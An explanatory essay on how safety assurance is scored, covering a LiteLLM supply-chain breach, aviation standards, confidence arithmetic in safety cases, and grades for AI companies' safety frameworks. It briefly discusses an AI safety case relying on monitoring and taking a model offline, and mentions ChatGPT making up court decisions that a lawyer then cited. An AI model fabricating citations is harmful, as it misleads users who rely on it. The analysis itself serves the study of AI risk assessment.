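LiteLLM makes software that gives developers one connection to more than 100 AI models. It advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification on its website, and Digital Today reports that the company had hired Delve twice for security certifications. On 24 March 2026, six days after the first accusations against Delve, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. These versions stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the computers that installed them.

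PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's estimate was about 40 minutes. Developers downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the latest version, which means many users received the malware without choosing that release.

Attackers got into LiteLLM through one of its security controls, the vulnerability scanner Trivy, which they had compromised a few days earlier. This exposed a token that let them publish under LiteLLM's name. LiteLLM said the damage spread further because it kept permanent release credentials where Trivy could reach them and had not pinned Trivy to a specific version. A checklist would still have given LiteLLM credit for scanning its software.

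The breach is only weak evidence that the certificates were worthless. Companies with thorough audits also suffer breaches, and a careful auditor might not have noticed how LiteLLM installed its scanner. The breach could have happened whether or not the accusations against Delve were true. LiteLLM has since left Delve and plans to get new certificates through another company, with independent auditors.

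According to LiteLLM, the attack did not affect its cloud service, which didn't use the malicious packages. If a certificate had covered only that service, a breach count like HITRUST's would have included the certified environment as breach-free for the year.

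## Safety standards and safety cases

Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants also work through lists of required activities, but some of their standards pair the list with a target failure rate. A completed list can then look like evidence that the system meets that target.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets one target range for dangerous failures in systems that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems in constant use.

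| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour of constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

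Engineers can often calculate a hardware failure rate from records of how often the parts fail. For software, the standard recommends development techniques, such as particular kinds of testing, and recommends them more strongly at the higher levels.

Aviation regulators require failures to be rarer the worse their consequences would be. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, explains that under US guidance, failures that could prevent a safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers usually take this to mean fewer than one failure per billion flight hours. DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software, calls for more work the worse a software failure would be. It has 71 objectives for the most critical software, Level A. The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 for Level A, 65 for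 Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. A typical objective is to ensure that developers can verify each detailed requirement.

### Why completed objectives don't establish a rate

Regulators want the failures that Level A guards against to be about a hundred times rarer than those for Level B, yet in DO-178B the two levels differed by a single objective. Level A also required more checks by people outside the development team, but nobody derived the hundredfold difference from this extra work. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate.

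Suppose two teams each complete all 71 objectives. One team's software has no faults, but every review and test missed a fault in the other's that causes a failure once in 10,000 flights. Their records look the same. Rushby also points out that DO-178C gives no explicit rationale for its methods, so a reader can't work out how much each objective contributes to safety.

The best evidence for the guidelines is the record of aircraft in service. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, and that Airbus A320-series aircraft alone had made over 62 million flights. Investigators had traced some incidents to faulty requirements, meaning that the software did what its specification said but the specification was wrong. DO-178C doesn't cover that kind of error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control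 software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The software behaved as specified, so the crashes don't contradict Rushby's statement, but they show that aircraft can be unsafe even when the statement is true.

The record also doesn't show how much the objectives contribute to safety. Airliners have trained pilots, backup systems and accident investigators as well as carefully developed software, and no comparable fleet has software whose developers skipped the objectives. Rushby adds that the record becomes less relevant as aircraft change, for example by becoming more autonomous.

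Rushby suggests a different way to connect the activities with safety, which is to treat them as evidence that the software has no faults at all. If c is the confidence that it has none, and f is the chance of a failure on each flight if it does have faults, then

chance of n flights without a failure = c + (1 − c) × (1 − f)ⁿ

With c at 99% and f at 1 in 1,000, the chance of a million flights without a failure is 99%, because faultless software never fails. Software known to fail once in 100,000 flights has the same chance of failing on its first flight, but would almost certainly fail within a million. Rushby thinks this explains how certification works. Regulators at first need only enough confidence for a small fleet to fly for a few months, and each period without failures then supports confidence in the next.

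The formula still needs a value for c, which Rushby treats as a matter of judgement. The formula also helps only if the software might be faultless. If an AI model's developers know that some prompts defeat its safeguards, c is zero, and they have to estimate how often the model fails.

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, cannot derive a rate from a standard, even indirectly. Barrett and colleagues note that no standard specifies how much assurance a given level of risk requires, so developers have to decide for themselves.

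### An argument instead of a list

A safety case includes an argument for why the evidence supports the claim that a system is safe, whereas a standard usually specifies only the evidence. Whoever chose the items in the standard presumably had an argument in mind, but the people who complete the list never see it.

To show the difference, Rushby reconstructs the argument behind one part of DO-178C, the review meant to establish that a program's high-level requirements match the requirements for the whole system. Two objectives mainly establish this, by checking that nothing is missing or wrong and that nothing unnecessary has been added. There are five other objectives, including one that the requirements be verifiable. Rushby suggests that some of these don't directly support the claim, but increase confidence that the developers could do the two main checks properly. A completion score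 would give a team 5 out of 7 whether it had skipped two supporting objectives or the two main ones, but in a safety case, skipping the main ones would leave the claim without support.

Britain turned to safety cases partly to stop companies from merely ticking boxes. In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. The offshore oil and gas industry was still using an older system in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. It adopted safety cases too after the inquiry.

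A company can still be wrongly convinced by a safety argument it wrote itself. Barrett and colleagues recommend that other people look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument, because they expect developers to look for evidence that their system is safe. In one of their examples, outside reviewers discovered that a missile defence system could launch by accident. Rushby worries mainly that a custom-made argument may have far fewer reviewers than a standard that a whole industry has examined, and therefore recommends starting from argument templates the industry has agreed on.

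Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe a coverage score for defeaters, which are doubts about an assurance case. The score, called a Baconian probability, gives the number of defeaters engineers have resolved out of those they have identified. A case with 23 of 25 defeaters resolved scores 23|25. Diemert and colleagues warn against reading this as an ordinary probability. The two remaining defeaters could be trivial or fatal to the case, and a team that looked less hard for doubts would have a shorter list to resolve.

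### Probability, confidence and belief

A safety case can involve a probability inside the claim, the confidence that the claim is true, and the belief about the system that results from combining them. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the combination:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + (1 − confidence) × risk if it is wrong

The insurer's engineers from the first section were 70% confident that the annual chance of a leak was 1 in 1,000. They put the chance at 5% if that claim was wrong, so the overall risk was about 1.6%. If they made the claim ten times stronger, at 1 in 10,000, and were still 70% confident, the risk would barely fall, to 1.5%. If they instead kept the original claim and found enough evidence to be 95% confident in it, the risk would fall to about 0.35%.

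The overall risk is also sensitive to the chance of a leak if the claim is false. With 95% confidence in the claim but a 50% chance of a leak if it is false, the overall risk would be 2.6%. A safety case is unlikely to contain a good estimate of the risk if the claim is false, because its purpose is to show that the claim is true.

Developers can be more confident in a safety claim if it allows for some risk. For example, it is hard to be confident that a model poses no cyber risk at all, but easier to be confident that the chance of losses above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby advise anyone who mainly wants a probability for the system to state it in the claim and argue for it explicitly.

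### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a safety case for an AI model that criminals might use for cyberattacks. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method and expanded part of an existing template with invented details. The case argues that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. In early 2025, they thought such an argument might be adequate for the models of the time, but they expected more capable models to need other kinds.

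Nobody can test a model for a type of attack that nobody has thought of. The case therefore argues that the developer would notice a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, before the damage became too great. This requires three things:

- monitoring detects the attack within one day;
- the developer updates the safety case within five days of that;
- the developer takes the model offline within one more day.

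The evidence for each step comes with an assumption. For the last step, the evidence is a successful drill, and the assumption is that the drill resembles a real emergency. Barrett and colleagues doubt this, because executives might hesitate to switch off a profitable product. The argument also assumes that no time passes between the steps. It has seven components: three pieces of evidence, an assumption for each, and the assumption about delays.

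The conclusion needs all seven. If they are independent, we can multiply the confidence in each. For 95% confidence overall, with the same confidence p in each component,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each component is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can't be more than this total, so for 95% confidence we need

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929

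Both methods therefore require about 99.3% confidence in every component. The sum of the doubts is exact only when no two components can be wrong together. Otherwise it overstates the total doubt, so it is a safe choice when nobody knows how the doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues wrongly describe the sum as exact when the doubts are independent.

Barrett and colleagues also tried lower illustrative confidence values, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence. Multiplying the values gave only about 20% confidence that the model would be offline in seven days. The other method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero because they totalled more than 100%.

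A complete safety case has many more components. If it has 100 independent components, each with 99.3% confidence, overall confidence is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. Without assuming independence, adding the 0.7% doubts guarantees only 30% confidence. For the product to reach 95%, each of the 100 components would need about 99.95%.

These methods also penalise thorough work. If an engineer notices an unstated assumption and adds it to the argument at 98% confidence, the overall confidence falls, although the system hasn't changed and the argument is more complete. Someone comparing two developers by overall confidence might prefer the one that wrote down fewer assumptions. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the figure by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues consider this ad hoc and subjective.

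### A panel of fifty copies

To assign a confidence to each component, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead of people and gave them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points.

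Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All the questions had appeared after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the test. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the website's human forecasters, even though some of the humans had more recent information.

The panel then estimated how likely various concerns about the cyber case were to prove justified. It gave 71% to the concern that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 67% to the concern that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to resolve most of these concerns, but an argument whose components need 99.3% confidence could hardly hold while they remain unresolved.

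Across ten runs of the panel, each estimate varied by only a few percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, which human panels often aren't, but fifty copies of one model can all make the same mistake because they share the same training data, even when they are assigned different job titles. The final average also gives more weight to copies whose estimates change least between rounds, so a copy that doesn't revise its estimate in response to good arguments counts for more.

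The forecasting test also provides little evidence about confidence as high as 99.3%, because the panel tended to avoid extreme probabilities and 100 questions are too few to check them. Suppose a panel gives 99.3% to 100 independent claims that each have a 98% chance of being true. There is about a 40% chance that no more than one will be false, so the panel could easily appear to be right. But seven components at 98% give an overall probability of only 87%, compared with 95% if each were at 99.3%.

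None of the 100 questions tested the panel on claims from a safety case. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining language models with human experts, and newer models may well forecast better than GPT-4o-mini. Either approach would still need testing on the kind of claim that safety cases contain.

### Twelve techniques and a failed test

Researchers proposed ways to calculate confidence long before anyone wrote safety cases for AI. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve of these techniques for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Most used networks of conditional probabilities or theories that track belief and uncertainty separately. The inventors typically showed that their technique gave a plausible answer for one example. Graydon and Holloway looked for similar examples where the answer was implausible, and found them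 for nine of the twelve techniques. For two of the other three, the inventors had published no example that anyone could reproduce.

One counterexample concerns a technique by Ayoub and colleagues. An assessor scores how sufficient the evidence is for each hazard, and the technique averages the scores, with equal weights in the published example. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. The evidence for each of the first 20 scores 0.80. Two kinds of evidence about the last hazard combine to give 0.815. The average is

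(20 × 0.80 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.801

Now suppose the evidence for hazard 20 turns out to be terrible, for example because the engineers' attempt to verify the design has failed. Its score drops to 0.05, and the average becomes

(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.765

The argument still passes, because the technique compares this score with the remaining uncertainty, which is only about 0.10. An engineer who saw only the total might never investigate a potentially fatal hazard.

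The total also depends on how engineers divide up the hazards. If they describe the first 19 as a single hazard, with the same evidence, there are three scores to average:

(0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 ≈ 0.555

Graydon and Holloway print 0.079 for this version, but the formula gives 0.555, so the score falls less than they report. Even so, a change of wording lowers it from 0.765 without making the system any more dangerous. As with a coverage score, the result depends on how someone wrote the list.

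Another technique's result barely depended on an essential assumption. In its inventors' example, the assessors were 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete, and the technique gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, which would mean the assessors were almost certain that the list was incomplete, confidence in the system's safety fell only to 86.4%.

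In a third technique, the assessor had to say whether there was information on the competence of the people who compiled the hazard list. Graydon and Holloway pointed out that a long record of incompetence would count as information, so an assessor could answer yes with very high confidence.

Only two of the twelve techniques came with an empirical assessment. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged the strength of short arguments, and the technique's answers differed from theirs about as much as their own answers differed when they judged the same argument twice. But the researchers had used the students' answers to set the technique's parameters, and the students could have been wrong. For the other technique, 21 safety experts watched a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral. Neither result shows that a system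 with 90% calculated confidence is safe more often than one with 70%.

Many practitioners are sceptical too. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of them had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce detailed evidence to a single number.

### Logic first, numbers second

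Bloomfield and Rushby set out a new method in December 2025 and argued that it avoids these counterexamples. They issued a further version in March 2026. The method requires assessors to check that every step of the argument is logically sound and deal with every serious doubt before they calculate anything. In the example with 21 hazards, the failed verification would leave the claim about hazard 20 unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The assessment would stop there, before anyone calculated an average.

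Once an argument has passed, the formula for calculating confidence in it depends on how its parts relate. The older methods of multiplying the confidence values or adding up the doubts ignored this, and Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend them for general use. With confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% in three supporting claims, their formulas give very different results.

| How the three claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
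|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their doubts may be related in any way | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | Average the confidences | 85% |
| All address the same concerns, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| All address the same concerns in independent ways | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

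An assessor who wrongly treats three necessary steps as three independent ways of addressing the same concern would report 99.7% when the correct figure could be 55%. The choice of formula may therefore matter more than the exact confidence assigned to each claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by requiring a separate claim that the formula's assumptions hold, and multiplying the result by the confidence in that claim. For example, if testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and an independent analysis gives 90%, the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessors are only 90% confident that the two methods are independent enough, the figure drops to about 89.6%, lower than for testing alone. The same multiplication fixes the problem with the incomplete list of hazards. With 90% confidence that the engineers have dealt with the listed hazards and 0.1%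 confidence that the list is complete, confidence in safety is 0.09%, not 86.4%.

In the example with 21 hazards, however, the logical check provides the protection, not the new arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their formulas, like most others, aren't very sensitive to one weak claim among many. If assessors accept 20 equally important claims, 19 with 95% confidence and one with 60%, the average is still 93%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to notice the 60% because they have to write it down, but an executive who sees only the average won't know that one claim is weak.

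They consider the complaint about dividing up hazards contrived, since a good argument divides naturally into parts. Their weighted formula answers the complaint better. Suppose one claim has 95% confidence, another has 50%, and each covers half the risk. The average is 72.5%. If an engineer splits the first claim into ten parts at 95% each, an unweighted average rises to 90.9%. But if the ten parts share the first claim's half of the weight, the weighted average stays at 72.5%. This works as long as someone can judge how much of the risk each part covers.

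The new method doesn't strengthen the AI case. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the three steps for taking a model offline and concluded that multiplying them was correct, because each step depends on the one before succeeding. Without the assumption about delays, they got 21.8%, the same as with the old product method. A developer could gain confidence by adding a second, independent way to stop an attack, but not by choosing a more favorable formula for the existing one.

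Bloomfield and Rushby give probability only a supporting role, even after a case has passed the logical check, because the confidence figures are subjective judgements and a number can hide how weak its basis is. They cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather but managers relied on numerical estimates that left out much of the uncertainty. Verbal estimates can also mislead: before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure.

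Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers to compare arguments, find weak points and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. In one invented example, engineers test a program against a reference that gives the correct output. With the assumed probabilities, a faulty program passes the tests 33% of the time. If the engineers first check that the specification is clear enough to test against, this falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air" these probabilities, so the percentages don't describe real programs. Working through them still showed how much depends on the reference, which the original argument had assumed to be correct. In the abstract of the March 2026 version, they still list logical soundness and the search for doubts as the primary criteria.

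### Checks against outcomes

Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests for any technique for measuring confidence. It should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and when it is applied to different but acceptable arguments for the same system. Systems with higher confidence should also have fewer accidents. The last test is the hardest, because accidents are rare and most companies keep their safety arguments confidential.

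None of the work described here reports that a technique has passed this test. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with probability theory and worked examples, and the panel of language models forecast events unrelated to safety cases. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty across a whole argument, and illustrates this with one simple example. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating confidence while a system is running, which could eventually help with testing by producing a record of confidence alongside a record of what happened.

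According to Rushby, reportable accidents in Britain's offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the move to safety-case regulation that followed the Piper Alpha disaster. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the disaster probably made companies more careful in other ways too. Accidents have also fallen under more traditional rules. British boiler explosions killed 636 people between 1866 and 1875 and 185 between 1886 and 1895, as design, operation and technology improved, even though boilers ran at much higher pressures by then. Neither comparison tests whether a confidence figure is accurate, since the regulators could have achieved the same results without calculating one.

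Researchers can start testing assessors' confidence figures before any accident occurs. Safety cases contain many smaller claims that researchers can soon check, such as whether a developer will take a model offline within a day during an unannounced drill. If assessors give 95% confidence to 200 such claims, about ten should turn out false. If 40 do, only 80% of the claims are true, and assessors should have about 21% confidence in an argument that requires seven independent claims of this kind to be true, instead of the 70% they would have calculated.

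## Scores for AI safety frameworks and AI governance maturity

A safety case concerns one system in one use. Most published scores for AI safety concern whole companies, and they come in three kinds.

| Kind of assessment | What the assessors read | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Framework grading | The text of a company's published safety policy | Percentage |
| Safety index | Public documents, test results, news reports and companies' survey answers | Letter grade |
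| Maturity model | Evidence of an organisation's internal practices | Level from 1 to 5 |

None of these results is an estimate of how likely a harm is.

### Marks for what a policy promises

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Twelve companies had done so and six had not when researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) marked each of the twelve documents against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

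Each mark is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Stelling and colleagues weight each criterion by how important they judge it to be and give the four groups of criteria equal weight.

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
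|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copies the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. It would score three times the median. (One table in the study gives 51% instead of 54%, because it enters 28% for analysing risks where the summary has 39%.)

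All these marks are based on text. Firm promises score higher than vague ones, so a company could raise its mark by changing "we may consider" to "we will" without changing its practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies with good practices and thin documents, and overrate companies that don't do what they wrote. For example, xAI's framework committed the company to sharing the results of its safety tests, but xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report, called a model card.

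A company also earns marks for including a process in the document, whether or not the process is good. It can score highly for defining the level of dangerous capability at which it will add safeguards, even if it sets that level so high that a dangerous model would be on sale before reaching it.

A few criteria involve probabilities because they concern risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, which it should ideally express as a severity and a probability. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this part. A company can set a risk tolerance without estimating its actual risk. A framework that set the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people would score well on these criteria even if the true chance were 1 in 50. To judge the true chance, a reader would need the company's own estimates, and Stelling and colleagues found that none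 of the twelve publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it has identified.

### How weights change the ranking

Anthropic leads the table by one point. If analysing risks counted double, OpenAI would narrowly overtake it.

The effect of weights is clearer in a score sheet published in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on large-scale risks from technology. The sheet covers only risk analysis at five companies, using criteria very similar to SaferAI's.

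| | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk tolerance | 35% | 7% | 16% | 3% | 24% | 57% |
| Turning it into working thresholds | 65% | 36% | 44% | 47% | 43% | 18% |
| **Total** | | **26%** | **34%** | **31%** | **36%** | **31%** |

Meta came first and Anthropic last. Google DeepMind and xAI tied at 31%. xAI stated how much risk it would accept but had weak thresholds for acting on it, while Google DeepMind had the best thresholds but stated almost no risk tolerance. If the two parts had equal weight, xAI would rise to first place with about 38%, and Google DeepMind would fall to 25%.

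The rankings differ again on individual criteria. On having a policy of halting development when the required safeguards aren't ready, Meta got 90%, Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI 10% each. On using a model of the risk to justify the thresholds, Google DeepMind got 90%, OpenAI and Meta 50% each, and Anthropic and xAI 10% each. A customer who cares most about whether a supplier will halt development would choose differently from one who cares most about the reasoning behind the thresholds, and the total scores wouldn't help either of them choose.

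When Stelling and colleagues graded the same part of the frameworks, all five companies scored lower, between 21% and 28%, and OpenAI was ahead of Meta. Stricter criteria may be one reason. The sheet's criterion was whether a company had defined its risk tolerance for *most* risks, while the later study's criterion covered *all* risks. Some of the frameworks had also changed. A reader who compared only the totals might think all five companies had become less careful.

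### An index of company grades

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected evidence until 3 June. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

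On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index draws on much more than policy documents. One domain includes models' results on safety tests, and another includes the outside testing that companies allow before a release. Other indicators cover protection for whistleblowers, positions on proposed laws, and military work. This gives a fuller picture of a company but makes the average harder to interpret. Anthropic's average of 2.66 combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for its plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. For a reader worried about losing control of such systems, the D+ is more relevant than the average.

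Companies can also affect their grades through what they disclose. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys, or the answers may have given the panel good practices to reward. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. The institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

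### What readers made of the grades

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was careful to tell readers that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. By contrast, Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opened by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". The experts had given Anthropic a C+, the highest average among nine companies. Krishan used the phrase to set up a contrast with a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a school, so the headline puts "safest" in quotation marks. But the contrast works only if readers accept that the ranking measures safety.

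In an earlier round of SaferAI's grading, the assessors graded documents. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) nevertheless said that 100% meant a company had implemented measures in an exemplary way. This mistake is easy to make because SaferAI's own definition of a 100% mark also calls the "implementation" exemplary.

The same company can get very different marks from different assessors. In an earlier grading of companies' safety policies, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. Stelling and colleagues gave the two companies 20% and 21%. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave the companies' frameworks a C and a C−.

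Companies revised their policies between these gradings, but that can't explain all of the difference. Google DeepMind lost marks in the Cambridge grading mainly because it had not yet published a policy on how it would handle more capable models. When it later published one, SaferAI's researchers gave it 20%, measured against what they would expect of a nuclear plant or an airline, a standard they call aspirational. Reading both scores as chances of safety would lead to the mistaken conclusion that publishing a safety policy made Google DeepMind far more dangerous.

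### What a maturity level combines

The AI maturity model by Dotan and colleagues uses the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary recommendations from NIST. As described earlier, low, medium or high marks on three criteria give a level from 1 to 5. The criteria are

- coverage: how many of the recommended activities on a topic the company carries out;
- robustness: whether it does them regularly, under a company-wide policy, with trained staff and enough money, and adapts them as things change;
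- input diversity: how wide a range of people it consults, inside and outside the company.

Companies with very different practices can reach the same level. One might have trained staff test all its AI systems for bias every month, but consult nobody outside the engineering team. Another might consult customers and civil society groups about every system, but test only when someone complains. If both cover every recommended activity, each gets two high marks and one low one, which puts both at level 3. The first company is more likely to notice when an update has made a system unfair.

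The level does not depend on what the tests find. Suppose a company's software for screening job applicants rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. If the company measures this thoroughly every month, consults widely about it and files the results, it can earn a 5 for evaluating and documenting bias even if the disparity continues. Other statements in the questionnaire cover the company's efforts to reduce risks, but the score does not depend on whether those efforts succeed.

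Dotan and colleagues deliberately chose not to score results. NIST's framework doesn't score them either. What counts as fair depends so much on the situation that they wanted organisations to define it for themselves. They accept that this lets a company look responsible while its systems do harm, and they cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

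Dotan and colleagues also report that NIST didn't design the framework to evaluate how closely an organisation follows it. NIST does publish tiers for privacy and cybersecurity, from which they took their idea of robustness, but it intends these to help organisations set priorities, not to serve as targets. They warn that people could misuse their model to give "a false assurance of compliance", and they say it is misguided to treat the model as a checklist. To address this, they ask evaluators to record the evidence and reasoning for every mark. This helps managers who read the evidence, but customers may see only the level.

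### Converting coverage into "residual risk"

Dotan and colleagues don't claim that their levels measure risk, but Bello and Hastings calculate how much risk remains at each level of maturity.

*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) is about employees who use personal accounts with chatbots such as ChatGPT for work. An employee might paste a customer list into one of these accounts, where the employer can't see or delete it. The paper lists seven families of technical controls against this. One blocks confidential text from leaving a computer, another restricts access to certain websites, and another limits which employees can open sensitive files. Coverage is the number of families in use divided by seven.

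They then define a "framework gap", the share of risks for which a company cannot enforce what existing AI guidance recommends. By their assessment, the guidance covers nearly all the risks on paper, about 92% to judge from their results. But its authors wrote it for AI systems that a company owns, so Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of this coverage is enforceable when the account belongs to an employee. With no technical controls, the gap is therefore

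1 − 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.77

As the company adds controls, the gap shrinks according to the formula

remaining gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × coverage)

| Control families in use | Coverage | Calculation | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.77 × 1 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.77 × (1 − 0.386) | 0.47 |
| 7 | 100% | 0.77 × (1 − 0.90) | 0.08 |

The 90% risk reduction in this table comes from the 0.90 that Bello and Hastings put into the formula, and the paper gives no measurement to support it. A manager could easily mistake the table for evidence that the seven families together remove 90% of the risk. The formula also has each family close about 0.10 of the gap, whichever family it is and whatever the company already has.

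Bello and Hastings acknowledge that coverage rises "by construction", that the direction of the trends is "structurally guaranteed", and that the model is not empirical. They declined to put numbers on staff training and clear accountability because doing so would "manufacture unsupported precision".

The same caution applies to one of their main conclusions, that banning personal AI tools barely reduces risk on its own. The model's baseline is a company with a ban and no technical controls, so the formula can't show a ban having any effect. A survey they cite is better evidence because it could have found that most employees followed the policy. It found instead that most used unapproved tools even though they knew the policy.

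### What the sensitivity test can show

A sensitivity test changes a model's assumptions to see whether its conclusions still hold. Bello and Hastings had set the share of guidance that is enforceable on personal accounts at 0.25, and they tested values from 0.15 to 0.40. The gap ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 with no controls and from 0.06 to 0.09 with all seven control families. For every value tested, the gap fell as coverage rose.

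The test shows that the starting gap depends heavily on a guess about enforceability. It can't show that controls reduce the gap, because the enforceable share changes only the starting figure. For any given level of coverage, the formula multiplies that figure by the same amount, so full coverage cuts the gap by exactly 90% whatever the enforceable share is.

The assumed value of 0.90 determines the size of the fall, and Bello and Hastings did not vary it. At 0.50, the gap with all seven families would be about 0.39 instead of 0.08. At 0.10, it would be 0.69, and a company might reasonably decide that the controls weren't worth buying.

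They also varied the weights in an overall governance score, which is on a scale from 1 to 5 and rises from 1.3 with no controls to 4.3 with all seven control families. The score combines an assumed reduction in risk, the share of risks for which the company can enforce the guidance (1 minus the gap), and coverage itself. All three go up when the company adds a control, so the score would rise with any positive weights and the test could not have had a different result.

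Replacing the 0.90 with a measured value would still not make the result the probability of a leak, because the formula ignores exposure. A firm with 20 employees and a firm with 20,000 would both have a gap of 0.08 if they used all seven families.

The figure also leaves out some harms that Bello and Hastings discuss. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Controls that look for sensitive data leaving the firm could not have caught this, because no sensitive data left. A law firm with full coverage could make the same mistake, and would need a rule that someone checks every citation to prevent it.

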